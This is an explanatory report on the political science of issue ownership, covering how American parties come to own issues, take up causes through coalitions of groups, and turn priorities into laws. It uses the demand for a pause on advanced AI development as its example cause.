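# Issue ownership and what a policy cause gains when a major party adopts it

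## What it means for a party to own an issue or adopt a cause

Issue ownership is the public's lasting belief that one political party is the best at handling an issue, or the most committed to it. In the United States, voters trust Democrats more on the environment, health care, education and the safety net, and Republicans more on immigration, crime, defense and low taxes, according to Warner's *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions*. Political scientists use the idea to explain what parties talk about in campaigns and why people vote as they do. It also bears on what supporters of a specific policy gain and lose when a major party adopts it, a question now facing groups that want governments to halt development of the most advanced AI.

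### Competing by emphasis

The theory began as an objection to the usual account of elections, which the economist Anthony Downs set out in 1957. In that account, parties take opposing positions on the same questions and each voter picks the party closest to his or her own view. Budge and Farlie (1983), in *Party competition*, weighed this "direct confrontation" against selective emphasis, in which each party talks about the subjects on which voters already trust it and says little about the others.

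Part of the reasoning goes back to the political scientist Donald Stokes, who pointed out in 1963 that some subjects have only one side (recounted in van der Brug, *Issue Ownership*, 2017). No party campaigns for more corruption or dirtier rivers. Parties compete on such subjects by claiming to care more about them or to handle them better.

Budge (1992), in *Postwar Issues in 23 Democracies*, reported that only about 10 percent of the sentences in election programmes referred to another party, and about 5 percent to other parties' stands on issues. Most of the text explained why some problem was urgent. Parties that discussed the same topic also tended to take the same side on it. For example, those that brought up defense supported military spending, while those that wanted less of it didn't mention the subject. Budge inferred that politicians think most voters see one obviously right course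 in each area and know which party will take it. If so, a party wins when its own issues dominate the campaign.

*Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik, 1996) tested the idea on American presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports, voters' own accounts of the country's important problems, and their votes. Candidates stressed different problems, and election outcomes followed the problems voters worried about. Those worries also helped predict individual votes, even after Petrocik controlled for the standard predictors. On this account, parties compete over salience, which is how much weight voters give an issue compared with others.

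Later work has softened the claim, and selective emphasis is best read as a tendency. *The Revelation Incentive for Issue Engagement in Campaigns* notes in its summary of earlier research that parties lean toward the issues that favor them but also address issues that hurt them, and spend a significant part of their campaigns on the same issues as their rivals. A party that ignored the public's biggest worries would look evasive.

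### Competence and association

Petrocik's definition of ownership combines the belief that a party is better able to handle a problem with the belief that it is more sincere about the problem and more committed to it because of what Petrocik called "a history of attention, initiative, and innovation." A voter can easily hold one belief without the other.

In *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012) distinguished two kinds of ownership. Competence ownership concerns which party voters think would handle an issue best. Associative ownership concerns which party they think of when the issue comes up, whether or not they rate or like that party. To measure association, they asked Belgian voters which party came to mind spontaneously for each issue, and told them that it need not be the party whose position they preferred. To measure competence, they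 asked voters to score every party from 0 to 10 on how suitable it was to deal with the issue.

The party voters associate with an issue is not always the one they rate most competent on it. Among Flemish voters, 95 percent associated the environment with the Greens, but only 59 percent rated the Greens most competent on it, alone or in a tie. By the same count, the Liberals reached 35 percent and the Christian Democrats 28 percent. Across all parties and issues, the two measures had almost no correlation. These figures come from a large web panel that was not representative of the population. A representative survey of the same 2009 elections asked only about association, and 87 percent of Flemish and 85 percent of Walloon respondents associated the environment with their Green party.

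This distinction probably applies less to the United States. In a two-party system, the party with the long record on an issue is usually also the one voters trust to handle it, and Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere (2015), in *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership*, expect the two kinds of ownership to overlap strongly there. The two can still diverge. In Searchlight Institute's *Crowding Out & Partisan Issue Priorities*, American voters saw the Republicans as focused on immigration but saw no clear single focus among the Democrats. Together with Warner's list, this suggests that a party can keep the public's trust on health care even if few people see health care as its main focus.

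The two beliefs also seem to change at different speeds. In *The (in)stability of voters' perceptions of competence and associative issue ownership*, Tresch and Feddersen (2018) asked Swiss voters which party was most competent on each of five issues and which cared most, once before the 2015 election campaign and again during it. Judgments of competence shifted more than judgments of who cared. Petrocik had given a reason to expect this, because voters blame a governing party for a war, a recession or a rise in crime, and it can quickly lose its reputation for competence. A reputation for caring rests on decades of attention and on ties to particular social groups, so one bad year damages it less.

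Some scholars require both beliefs. *What Are the Sources of Political Parties' Issue Ownership?* (Stubager and Slothuus, 2012) defines ownership as voters at large seeing a party as both particularly competent on an issue and particularly dedicated to it. By this stricter standard, the Flemish Greens' ownership of the environment is real but much weaker than the 95 percent figure implies.

### What the usual poll question picks up

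Nearly all the American evidence comes from slightly different versions of one survey question. In the American National Election Study, the main academic survey of US voters, respondents say which party they "trust to do a better job handling" each issue. Walgrave and colleagues reviewed 35 studies in 2015 and found that definitions of issue ownership usually mentioned both competence and commitment, but most of the surveys covered only competence.

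The question is an imperfect measure even of competence, because people tend to name the party they already support, whatever the issue. In the 2012 Belgian data, a party's competence score on an issue had a correlation of 0.68 with the respondent's general agreement with that party's ideas; for association the figure was 0.05 (on a slightly different statistic). Answers also reflect agreement with a party's policies. The 2015 review describes an experiment in which Andrew Therriault asked some questions about which party was "better qualified" and others about which had "better ideas." Therriault found that the traditional wording mixed the two and was the most prone to partisan bias. In another study from the review, Markus Wagner and Eva Zeglovits interviewed 20 people in depth about how they arrived at an answer. Many drew on how much the party seemed to care about the issue and on whether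 they agreed with its position.

Recent events also distort survey measures of issue ownership. A respondent who says during a recession that the opposition would handle the economy better may be judging the last twelve months rather than expressing a lasting belief about either party.

Stubager (2018), in *What Is Issue Ownership and How Should We Measure It?*, ran experiments in a nationally representative survey, concluded that the standard question lacks validity, and recommended replacing it. Van der Brug would go further and drop competence from models of issue ownership, leaving only the priority a party gives the issue.

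That seems too strong for American purposes, because partisans' answers still carry information about the issue. In a survey published on the London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2022), Democrats and Republicans each rated their own party better on all six issues, but gave it a significantly smaller advantage on issues the other party owned. Green and Jennings, in *Three Concepts of Issue Competence*, found something similar in 10,920 survey items from five countries. A party's supporters, its opponents and independents disagreed about how good the party was, but tended to agree about which issues were its strong and weak ones. The usual question is therefore a fairly good guide to which issues a party is more trusted on, though a poor guide to how much people trust it on any one issue.

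### The handling margin

The handling margin measures that pattern as the share of respondents who say party A handles an issue better, minus the share who say party B does. If 45 percent name A on health care, 35 percent name B and the rest name neither, A's margin is +10 points.

Taken alone, +10 says little. Suppose A leads by 10 points on health care, the economy, crime and the environment alike. Then A is simply the more popular party that month, and it owns none of the four in particular. To find out whether an issue does anything special for A, subtract A's average margin across all the issues from its margin on that one:

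adjusted margin on an issue = margin on that issue − average margin across all issues

In the invented example below, A starts as the more popular party. A scandal then costs it 20 points on everything.

| Issue | Margin before the scandal | Margin after the scandal | Adjusted margin, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | +25 | +5 | +15 |
| Economy | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Crime | +10 | −10 | 0 |
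| Environment | −5 | −25 | −15 |
| Average | +10 | −10 | 0 |

The adjusted margins show that A's special strength was health care in both periods and B's was the environment. The scandal changed only how much people liked A. Someone who looked only at the raw margins would wrongly conclude that A had lost the economy and crime to B and was close to losing health care.

Researchers make the same correction with more elaborate methods. In *Modeling issue competence over time*, Nyhuis, Baumert and colleagues (2025) estimate an overall level of competence for each German party and treat its reputation on each issue as a departure from that level. They applied the method to roughly 100,000 respondents between 2009 and 2023 and found that reputations changed gradually, while the raw percentages fluctuated much more. Green and Jennings instead rank each party's issues against one another. They count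 a gain or a loss only when an issue moves at least two places, enters or leaves the top third of the party's list, and the change lasts for two election cycles. Defense was the Republicans' best issue in every cycle from 1984 to 2008, then dropped to eighth in the next one.

Adjusted margins always average zero, so they depend on which issues the pollster included. If the pollster adds three issues that favor B, A's adjusted margin rises on all the others. An adjusted lead also doesn't make a party the owner of an issue. If the scandal had lowered A's margins by 30 points, its raw margin on health care would have been −5 and its adjusted margin still +15. Health care would have been A's best issue, but more voters would have preferred B on it. A convincing claim of competence ownership therefore needs both a raw lead and an adjusted lead, sustained over several years. One year is not enough,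 partly because chance alone can shift a 10-point margin by five or six points either way in a poll of 1,000 people.

### An issue is broader than a cause

In this report, a cause is a specific policy demand and the people organized behind it. These demands are usually much narrower than the issues pollsters ask about, such as "the environment" or "health care," so a party can own an issue while rejecting a cause within it. For example, a party can be the one voters trust on the environment and still refuse to close coal plants by a given date.

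The gap exists because people agree less as questions become more concrete. Van der Brug uses this point to argue against the idea of one-sided issues. Everyone prefers a clean environment to a polluted one, but the debate is about how much economic growth to give up for it. Everyone wants less crime, but left and right disagree about whether to reduce it through punishment or social work. Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013) limits issue ownership in the United States to "consensus issues," where most people share the goal, and excludes subjects such as abortion and guns. A cause can concern either kind of subject, but even on a consensus issue it is a claim about means, on which people usually disagree.

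Health care shows how far owning an issue can be from adopting a particular cause. Americans have told pollsters since 1945 that Democrats would handle health care better, usually by double-digit margins. Labor unions were among the party's most important allies on the issue, and they wanted universal coverage. Egan recounts that in the mid-1970s the unions helped defeat a national health insurance plan because it did not go far enough, even though Senator Edward Kennedy, the Democrats' best-known advocate on health care, was one of its sponsors. The party's ownership of health care was never in doubt, but it did not determine which plan the party would back.

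A party can also adopt a cause without coming to own the issue. In 2003, a Republican Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the federal health program for older people, but the Democrats' lead on health care hardly changed.

Artificial intelligence is a broad issue of the same kind. The demand that government halt development of the most advanced AI until stated safety conditions are met (the pause demand) is a cause. A party could win the public's trust on AI without ever supporting the pause demand.

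Evidence that a party has adopted a cause has to come from the party's own conduct, because a lead in the polls cannot show it. A major party has adopted a cause when it has taken up that cause in its platform, its leaders' stated priorities, its coalition of allied groups, and its members' votes.

A party's platform is the easiest place to check whether it has adopted a cause. Few voters read platforms, as Budge concedes, but journalists do, and the text comes straight from the party. Budge also found that platforms contain few specific pledges, mostly on marginal matters. A paragraph about AI is therefore weak evidence that a party has adopted the cause of a pause, unless it calls for one.

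The Republican Party's commitment to tax cuts is one of the most complete examples of the other marks in American politics. Ronald Reagan showed that tax cuts were a leader's priority by making a bill to cut income tax rates by about 30 percent the centerpiece of his 1981 program. Egan dates the party's alliance with anti-tax activists to the 1970s and writes that on issues like this one it is hard to tell where the activists' domain ends and the party's begins. The conservative writer Ramesh Ponnuru observed in 2012 that no Republican in Congress had voted for a broad-based tax increase since 1990.

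In 1990, President George H. W. Bush broke with his party's opposition to tax increases by agreeing to a deficit deal with the Democrats that raised taxes. Conservatives blamed the deal for his defeat two years later. The allied groups had not abandoned the cause, and the party's members went back to voting as before. A party can add language to its platform with almost no effort, and a leader can drop a priority within a week. Allied groups and a long run of votes are harder to undo, so they deserve more weight when the four signs of adoption conflict, as they will for most causes, because few have all four.

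### The American rules

What a party can do for a cause also depends on how the United States chooses candidates and passes laws.

Ordinary voters pick each party's candidates in primaries before the general election. Turnout is usually low, so an organized group can threaten to unseat a sitting member of its own party. In June 1978, Senator Clifford Case of New Jersey, a liberal Republican, lost his party's primary to Jeffrey Bell, an anti-tax activist who had worked for Reagan. Californians voted to cap their property taxes on the same day.

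Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 voting members and the Senate with 100, and a bill must pass both. In each chamber the majority party chairs the committees, and a chair can usually block a bill by never scheduling it. The majority's leaders also largely decide which bills reach a vote of the full chamber, a power known as agenda control. House members can get around their leaders if 218 of them sign a petition to bring a bill to the floor, but this rarely succeeds. When a party wins a majority by a single seat, therefore, what Congress considers changes far more than the balance of opinion among its members.

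Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to end debate, so a party with 53 senators needs seven from the other side. Nominations and certain budget bills, including many tax cuts, need only a simple majority. A bill to ban or halt a technology would almost certainly need 60 votes.

The president can veto a bill that both chambers pass, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. A party that controls only one chamber can pass bills there without changing the law. In March 2012 the Republican House passed a budget plan with large cuts in income tax rates, the product of decades of work by the party and its anti-tax allies. Democrats held the Senate and the White House, and the cuts did not become law.

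## How a party gains an issue and why it takes up a cause

Parties try to improve their reputation on an issue by talking about it. Even one short message can help a little, mainly among people who already like the party. *The Limits of Issue Ownership Dynamics*, by Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch, reports two experiments on this from the Belgian campaigns of 2007 and 2009. Members of a web panel watched three or four minutes of the evening news. Most saw a version with a fake 30-second item in which a party leader calmly set out the party's real views on one issue, such as crime. A control group saw the broadcast without it. Participants rated each party's competence on each issue from 0 to 10, some weeks before watching and again straight after.

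In 2007, with 1,365 participants, the clip raised the party's score on the issue by an average of 0.20 points. In 2009, with 613, the average gain was only 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. But two of the five groups that saw a clip that year had watched the Liberal leader, Bart Somers, and a scandal about Somers had broken between the two rounds of questions. Without those groups the gain was 0.33. In both years it depended heavily on how far people had agreed with the party's ideas beforehand:

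| Earlier rating of the party (0 to 10) | Gain in 2007 | Gain in 2009, without the Somers groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

Leaving out Somers is reasonable, but it reduced the 2009 sample to 402 people, so the second experiment is a weaker confirmation than it appears in the table. Both experiments also measured the effect of a single clip immediately after people saw it, so they can't show whether the gain lasted or what years of repetition would do. The filter could be even stronger in a two-party system, where voters tend to be more loyal.

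Talk is only one source of a party's reputation. Stubager and Slothuus used a survey of 4,018 Danes, taken after the 2007 election, to compare four others: which side a voter identifies with, the voter's policy views, whether the voter thinks things have improved under the government, and which social groups the voter thinks each side represents. Respondents said whether a Social Democratic or a right-wing government would be better on each of four issues. The researchers estimated each source's effect while holding the others constant.

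Partisanship made the most difference overall. On the environment, strong supporters of the right were 65 percentage points less likely than strong supporters of the left to name the Social Democrats. Policy views made a difference of up to 43 points, and judgments about whether the environment had improved up to 50.

Ties to social groups, which the survey covered only for taxes and the distribution of wealth, had about half the effect of partisanship. People who thought the right best represented the poorest Danes were 31 points less likely to name the Social Democrats as better at securing a just distribution of wealth. Those who thought the right best represented the well-off were 32 points more likely to name the right as better at keeping taxes down. The second figure depends on a small minority, because 94 percent of respondents linked the well-off with the right. The survey also compares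 different people at one time and doesn't follow a party as its reputation changes. But beliefs about group ties correlated only modestly with partisanship (0.33 at most), so people were not simply crediting their own party with representing everyone.

If a party's reputation depends partly on the groups it represents, supporters of a cause who join its coalition may eventually change which issues voters think the party handles well.

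### Parties as coalitions of policy demanders

Most theories treat a party as a team of politicians who choose policies to win office. On that view, a party takes up a cause when its leaders expect the cause to win votes. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) instead describes American parties as coalitions of policy demanders, which are interest groups and organized activists that work inside a party to win specific policies. These groups agree on a shared program and then choose politicians who will carry it out.

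"A Theory of Political Parties" explains the logic with an invented country. Shepherds want a tariff on imported wool, which would make everyone's clothes more expensive. Teachers want new schools, coffee growers want a highway and the clergy want limits on alcohol. No group is large, but together they can elect a president, so each trims its demand and all back the same candidate. The growers, for example, settle for a two-lane highway instead of a four-lane one. Some elections later, a rival coalition elects a president who ignores its groups, spends most of the budget on fireworks for a popular holiday and wins again. The groups learn to pick nominees who have already proved their loyalty.

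This is why the theory emphasizes nominations. A group that lobbies a sitting official can see how the official votes, but it can't easily see whether the official is doing the harder work of building support for a bill behind the scenes. The group has more leverage before the nomination, when several people want the seat and few voters are paying attention. It can then hold out for someone who already believes in its cause.

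Voters still limit what the groups can demand. Bawn and colleagues call the range of positions that voters can't tell apart the "electoral blind spot." In 2000, only 57 percent of American voters could say that Republicans had held the House majority before that year's election, and some of those were guessing. A party therefore risks little by granting a demand that few voters follow, but it can lose an election by granting one that most voters notice and dislike, such as busing children to integrate schools.

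Some evidence supports this account. Marty Cohen, who helped develop it, studied about 100 congressional districts and found that an important part of the Republican gains of the 1990s came from replacing candidates who were noncommittal on abortion with candidates who opposed it. Cohen, Hans Noel and John Zaller also compared districts by how closely they matched local media markets. Where the match is close, voters hear more about their own representative. In turbulent years such as 1994, members with extreme voting records were more likely to lose in those districts. Inattention therefore seems to protect extreme politicians, but this doesn't establish that groups made them extreme, since they may have held those views anyway.

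Bawn and colleagues acknowledge that decisive tests are hard to find. McCarty and Schickler (2018) argued that theories of party also need to account for the distinctive roles of officeholders and voters, and for formal party organizations. Their objection has force because a group that chooses a nominee still needs voters to elect that person.

### Three routes to a new position

The political scientist David Karol, in the 2009 book *Party Position Change in American Politics*, gives politicians a larger role, as managers of the party's coalition. Karol describes three ways they change a party's position.

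A party may take up a cause to keep its existing coalition together. When a group already in the party wants something new, the party's politicians follow. Karol's main example is trade, but Bawn and colleagues retell a more direct one from civil rights. In the 1940s, Republicans in Congress turned against laws to stop discrimination in hiring because business owners disliked federal interference. Joe Martin, the Republican Speaker of the House, had some personal sympathy for such a law, but in 1947 he explained that the industrialists who supported the party "would stop their contributions" if it passed one.

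Politicians may also bring a new group into their party, as both parties did on abortion and gun control. Karol (2023), in *How Does Party Position Change Happen?*, traced this process for gay rights. A few politicians form ties with the group, and its presence in the party encourages others to seek its support. As more politicians seek it, more of the group's members back the party, which gives the remaining politicians a stronger reason to take up its cause.

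The Democratic Party took decades to adopt gay rights. When Representative Bella Abzug, a New York Democrat, introduced the first gay rights bill in Congress in 1974, only one colleague co-sponsored it. Over the next four years, fewer than 10 percent of House Democrats co-sponsored the main bill against discrimination. Meanwhile, activists formed Democratic clubs, as well as a caucus at the party's 1980 convention. By 2012, at least a sixth of the fundraisers who each collected $500,000 or more for President Barack Obama's re-election were gay. All Democrats in Congress now support gay rights.

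Changing public opinion can't explain all of this, because senators who faced the same voters moved apart. In 2003 and 2004, thirteen states had one senator from each party. The Human Rights Campaign, the leading gay rights lobby, scored the median Democrat among them at 75 percent and the median Republican at zero. In 2019 and 2020, nine states had such pairs, and the medians were 87 percent and zero. The religious right had joined the Republican coalition and kept most of the party's politicians from changing their position, even after many Republican voters had changed theirs. In December 2022, when about 55 percent of Republicans supported same-sex marriage, House Republicans voted 169 to 39 against it.

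Karol also found that many sitting members changed their positions. Earlier scholars thought this was rare, because a politician who switches looks unprincipled. If they had been right, a party could have taken up a cause only as its members retired or lost, which takes a long time in a Congress where most incumbents win.

The remaining reason a party takes up a cause is to broaden its appeal. On what Karol calls "groupless" issues, such as defense and the budget, politicians try out positions that might attract new voters. No organized group inside the party holds them to those positions, so they can presumably drop one as easily as they took it up. A cause adopted this way is less secure than one backed by a group.

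### When local parties move first

The order in which people in a party change their minds helps show how far a cause has got. In an influential account of civil rights, Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that national leaders moved first. They put the turning point in 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, backed the Civil Rights Act and the Republican presidential nominee, Barry Goldwater, opposed it. In their view, activists and voters then sorted themselves to match.

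Schickler dates the change about twenty years earlier and traces it to much lower levels of the party. Schickler, Kathryn Pearson and Brian Feinstein found that the Democrats in Congress who gave civil rights the most support in the 1940s came from districts with many union members, not districts with many Black residents. Feinstein and Schickler also found that activists and mid-level officials at state Democratic conventions began taking pro-civil-rights positions in that decade, while the national party still depended on segregationists in the South.

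Unions were crucial to the Democrats' shift toward civil rights. A U.S. Studies Online review of Schickler's book on the subject emphasizes the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation founded in 1935 that pressed New Deal liberals to address the concerns of Black Americans. In 1948, unions and liberal groups won a strong civil rights plank at the Democratic national convention, and southern segregationists left to form their own party. When another walkout looked possible in 1952, the president of the United Auto Workers was willing to let the southerners leave.

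Republicans took longer, and their national platforms still supported civil rights in 1960. But in 1961 the organizer F. Clifton White began recruiting conservative activists, many of them southerners, who became the core of Goldwater's campaign for the nomination.

This is good evidence that Johnson and Goldwater were responding to pressure that had been building in their parties for years, but weaker evidence that politicians never led. Black migration to northern cities had given some northern Democrats their own reasons to support civil rights, and Bawn and colleagues concede that politicians may have acted before the activists whom Schickler and Feinstein studied.

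Around two decades passed between the first state party conventions that favored civil rights and the Civil Rights Act. A state party's resolution is a sign that a cause has allies, but it can come many years before the national party acts.

### Schlozman's bargain

Some groups become so much a part of a party that they shape its priorities for decades. The political scientist Daniel Schlozman calls them anchoring groups in the 2015 book *When Movements Anchor Parties*. Organized labor became one for the Democrats in the 1930s, and the Christian Right became one for the Republicans from the late 1970s. An anchoring group commits to one party and tries to change what that party stands for, whereas an ordinary pressure group, such as the drug industry, deals with both parties and wants little beyond its own profits.

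Schlozman describes the alliance as an exchange that begins when the movement offers the party something it can't get elsewhere, usually votes and the money, time and networks that produce them. The party's pragmatists then ask whether the movement gives them a better path to a majority than the alternatives, and whether they can take it in without driving away the groups they already have. Schlozman calls this "a tall order" in a summary reprinted in *Daniel Schlozman* (Zeringue, 2015).

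If a party and a movement form an alliance, the party delivers policy, and the movement limits its demands and its behavior. The movement has to protect its allies, so it can no longer speak freely. Schlozman told Engler and Engler in *How to Take Over a Political Party* that the clearest example came in the late 1940s, when the labor movement expelled its Communist-led unions as the Cold War intensified. Those unions contained many of the movement's most dedicated organizers. He still thinks such a sacrifice is worth making, because American rules make it very hard for a movement to win through a party of its own.

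When a movement and a party have compatible interests, brokers still have to do the practical work of bringing them together. These are mid-level people with close ties to both, who look for candidates and policies that each side can accept.

The book also covers movements that failed to make such a bargain last. Abolitionists got inside the Republican Party but lost their place as Reconstruction collapsed. The Populists of the 1890s, a movement of indebted farmers mostly in the South and West, never secured a lasting place in a major party. They formed their own party and wanted, among other things, more money in circulation and public ownership of the railroads. In 1896, the Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan on a platform that endorsed the unlimited coinage of silver, the Populists' best-known demand, but not public ownership of the railroads. The Populists nominated Bryan too,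 he lost, and their party soon fell apart. The Democrats had taken the movement's most popular demand and many of its voters without giving it a lasting place in their coalition.

The movement against the Vietnam War wanted the Democrats to end a war that a Democratic president had escalated, and many of its members wanted a much smaller American military role in the world. When George McGovern, an antiwar senator, won the party's nomination in 1972, the main union federation refused to endorse him, and he lost 49 of the 50 states. To a Democratic pragmatist, the movement had failed to bring the party a majority and had driven away its most important ally.

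Many antiwar activists later rose to senior positions in the party, but Schlozman points out that they brought no organized movement with them. By the 1990s, some supported military intervention. The rise of activists within a party is therefore poor evidence that the party has adopted their cause.

That judgment may be too harsh on the antiwar movement. Waging Nonviolence's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over?* credits the movement with helping to end the war and the draft. It also cites the scholar Stephen Zunes, who argues that fear of renewed protest deterred large interventions for the next three decades. His argument is plausible for Central America in the 1980s, where the Reagan administration did not send troops to fight directly, but much less convincing for 1991, when the United States had about half a million troops in the Persian Gulf. The effect of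 the protests is also hard to separate from the effect of losing a long and costly war.

### Piven's case for disruption

In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven, a political scientist and sociologist, and Richard Cloward argued that poor people win most when they stop cooperating, through tactics such as rent strikes, sit-ins and boycotts. Politicians need majorities, which they build by keeping very different groups together. Disruption forces those groups to take sides. Leaders who fear that their coalition will split either offer reforms to hold it together or turn to repression.

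According to Piven, leaders ignore groups that support them quietly. In an extreme form of this, which political scientists call electoral capture, a party neglects a group because the group has no other party to turn to. Schlozman thinks movements face a greater danger outside the party, where politicians can forget them as soon as they drop out of the news. Schlozman also argues that no American movement has kept up effective militancy across society for decades. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which organized welfare recipients, was impressive at its height and then collapsed quickly.

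Piven and Schlozman disagree less than the slogans suggest. Piven accepts that disruption drives some people away and that protesters need sympathetic blocs of voters. She and Cloward spent years promoting voter registration and helped win a 1993 law that lets people register at welfare and driver's license offices. Schlozman accepts that militancy matters at certain moments. Piven's account best explains how a movement wins its first concessions, and Schlozman's best explains how it keeps them after the protests end.

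Most of the famous victories don't show whether outside pressure or work inside a party matters more, because they involved both. Workers struck on a huge scale in 1934, and in the same decade their unions became central to the Democratic coalition, so the 1935 law that protected the right to organize could support either explanation. The Civil Rights Act followed both mass protest and two decades of work by unions and liberals inside the Democratic Party.

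A better test would examine years with little disruption. If Piven is right, a movement's gains should come in bursts during disruption and stop soon afterward, even if the movement has joined a party. If Schlozman is right, a movement allied with a party should keep making gains in those years, or at least hold on to those it has, while an independent movement of similar strength loses some of its own.

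To check this, a researcher would need dated records of what each movement won, and movements that started out about equally strong. Otherwise the comparison would favor Schlozman's view, since parties prefer to admit movements that are already large and well organized. It could also favor Piven's, because disruption often breaks out during depressions and wars, when governments might have acted anyway. Schlozman's five cases are too few and too different from one another to rule out either problem.

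The researcher would also have to decide in advance what counts as an alliance. Schlozman does not treat the gay rights movement as an anchoring group. He credits its success to cultural persuasion and admits that he might have given it the wrong advice. But Karol describes clubs, caucuses and donors that place the movement well inside the Democratic Party. Its victories could therefore be evidence either that a movement can win without a party or that it wins by joining one, depending on how the researcher defines an alliance.

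## Legislative priority: from a party's issue to a law

Most groups that join a party want it to pass laws. When an American party governs, it passes more major laws on the issues it owns and spends more on them. But those laws may not include what a particular group wants, and majority parties achieve nothing on about half of the priorities their leaders announce.

### How governing parties treat the issues they own

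The main evidence that ownership carries over into lawmaking comes from Egan, who combined thousands of survey questions from four decades to estimate which party owned each issue. The parties mostly owned the same issues around 2010 as in the 1970s. Egan tested three explanations for this. Voters might like the owning party's policies on the issue, see conditions improve when it governs, or notice that it puts the issue first.

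Voters' policy preferences do not explain why one party had the better reputation on an issue. Over several decades, the typical voter agreed more with Republicans on jobs policy and more with Democrats on foreign policy, although Democrats had the better reputation on jobs and Republicans on foreign policy. Better results do not explain these reputations either. National statistics, such as crime rates and school test scores, did not improve detectably when the party that owned the issue was in power, and most people paid too little attention to such figures to credit a party for them.

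The evidence supported the third explanation. Both party leaders and ordinary supporters ranked their party's owned issues above others. To see whether parties acted on these priorities in office, Egan used federal budget records and political scientist David Mayhew's list of landmark laws. A party in power passed more major laws on the issues it owned and spent more on them.

Taxes and health care are Egan's leading examples. Republicans led the large income tax cuts of 1981, 1986, 2001 and 2003, while Democratic presidents signed most of the major expansions of health coverage. But several of these laws also needed the other party's support. Democrats held the House when it passed Reagan's 1981 and 1986 tax laws, and Republicans controlled the Congress that created the Children's Health Insurance Program in 1997, under President Bill Clinton.

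It is also unclear how much owning an issue causes a party to legislate on it. Under Egan's definition, parties create and reinforce their reputations by passing laws and spending money, so public trust may largely result from the party's effort. If so, a group that raised its party's poll lead on an issue would not necessarily get more laws, and would do better to change what the party's leaders and activists care about.

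### How much attention ownership brings

Green and Jennings measured the effect in *Party Reputations and Policy Priorities* by comparing voters' opinions of governing parties with what those parties did next. They sorted about 8,000 survey results into eleven topics, such as health, defense and the environment. For each election cycle, they ranked the governing party's topics from best rated (11) to worst rated (1) and tested whether the ranking predicted how much attention each topic received in the following cycle.

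For the United States, they measured attention in major laws and in the president's annual State of the Union address from 1947 to 2012. For Britain, they used acts of Parliament and the Queen's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the session, from 1950 to 2010. They gave more weight to American laws that the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress, had covered at greater length.

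The main estimate is that each step up the ranking raises a topic's share of the State of the Union by 5.43 percentage points. Green and Jennings multiply this by ten to get a gap of 54 points between a president's highest- and lowest-ranked topics. No real speech could fit this pattern, because eleven topics can average at most about 9 percent each, and steps of 5.43 points would leave the lowest-ranked topic with −18 percent.

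The figure is so large because the model lets the effect shrink as conditions change. Under unified government, when one party holds the House and the presidency, it works like this:

effect of one rank = 5.43 − (a × salience) − (b × popularity)

Salience is the percentage of people who name the topic as the country's most important problem, and popularity is the party's percentage in polls of voting intentions. The estimates of a and b are both positive. So 5.43 is the effect for a party with no support in the polls, on a topic that nobody names as the most important problem.

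The effect reaches zero when the president's party polls at about 50 percent. If it changes linearly between those two polling levels, then at 45 percent each topic would get about half a percentage point more of the speech than the topic ranked just below it. The gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked topics would be roughly five points, which is still noticeable when the average topic gets nine. The estimate for major laws, 6.41 points per rank, needs the same correction for polling.

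Three conditions weaken the effect:

- **Public concern.** Once about a quarter of the public names a topic as the most important problem, the governing party's reputation on it no longer clearly predicts how much attention it gets.
- **A popular governing party.** Green and Jennings suggest that an unpopular party has few strengths left beyond its best issues and needs its core supporters. A popular one can afford to compete for issues the other party owns.
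- **Divided government.** Ownership has less influence on laws when different parties hold the House and the presidency. For speeches the estimate points the same way, but it could easily be chance.

A party's reputation therefore seems to matter most when the party is weak and the subject worries few voters. This fits the theory that organized groups get the most from a party on issues voters pay little attention to.

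The evidence is less solid for laws than for speeches. When Green and Jennings replaced the ranking with the raw handling margin, the effect on the State of the Union was at least as strong, but the effect on laws disappeared in both countries. A measure much like the adjusted margin also gave inconsistent results outside the State of the Union.

The British findings are weaker still. In the simplest model, governments passed fewer acts on the topics they were strongest on. The effect turned positive only after Green and Jennings added salience and popularity. Some of the variables were also so closely correlated (above 0.9) that the model could hardly separate their effects. Adding the Queen's Speech to the data made the results more consistent.

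Both studies also count laws by subject, regardless of direction, so laws that loosen pollution rules and laws that tighten them both count as environmental. Even a strong effect would only show that a party spends its time on a subject, which helps a cause mainly if the party already agrees with it.

### Who decides what Congress considers

Agenda control helps explain why the governing party's own priorities get so much of Congress's time. Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government* summarizes the best-known account, by the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins. In this account, members of the majority party give their leaders substantial power to block bills that would divide the party and to help pass laws that members can boast about at the next election.

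The majority party's leaders can block a bill that most of the House supports. Suppose the majority party has 225 seats and the minority 210, and a bill has the support of 80 majority members and 170 minority members. That is 250 votes, well over the 218 it needs to pass. But the other 145 majority members oppose the bill, and the leaders owe their positions to those members, so they never schedule a vote on it.

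Suppose a different bill has 150 supporters in the majority party and 60 in the minority. Its 210 votes are 40 fewer than the first bill had, but the leaders have good reason to schedule it and look for the eight more it needs. A cause that most of the majority party supports can therefore get further than a more popular cause whose supporters are spread across both parties. The advantage lasts only while that party holds the chamber, because the other party's leaders can keep the cause off the floor when they take over.

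A party out of power can influence what the government talks about. In a 2010 study of the Danish parliament, Christoffer Green-Pedersen and Peter Mortensen found that parties used speeches and motions to emphasize the issues they owned, but that governing parties had less freedom to do so. People expect a government to respond to whatever problem is prominent. They don't expect this of the opposition, so it can keep raising a favorable issue until the government has to address it.

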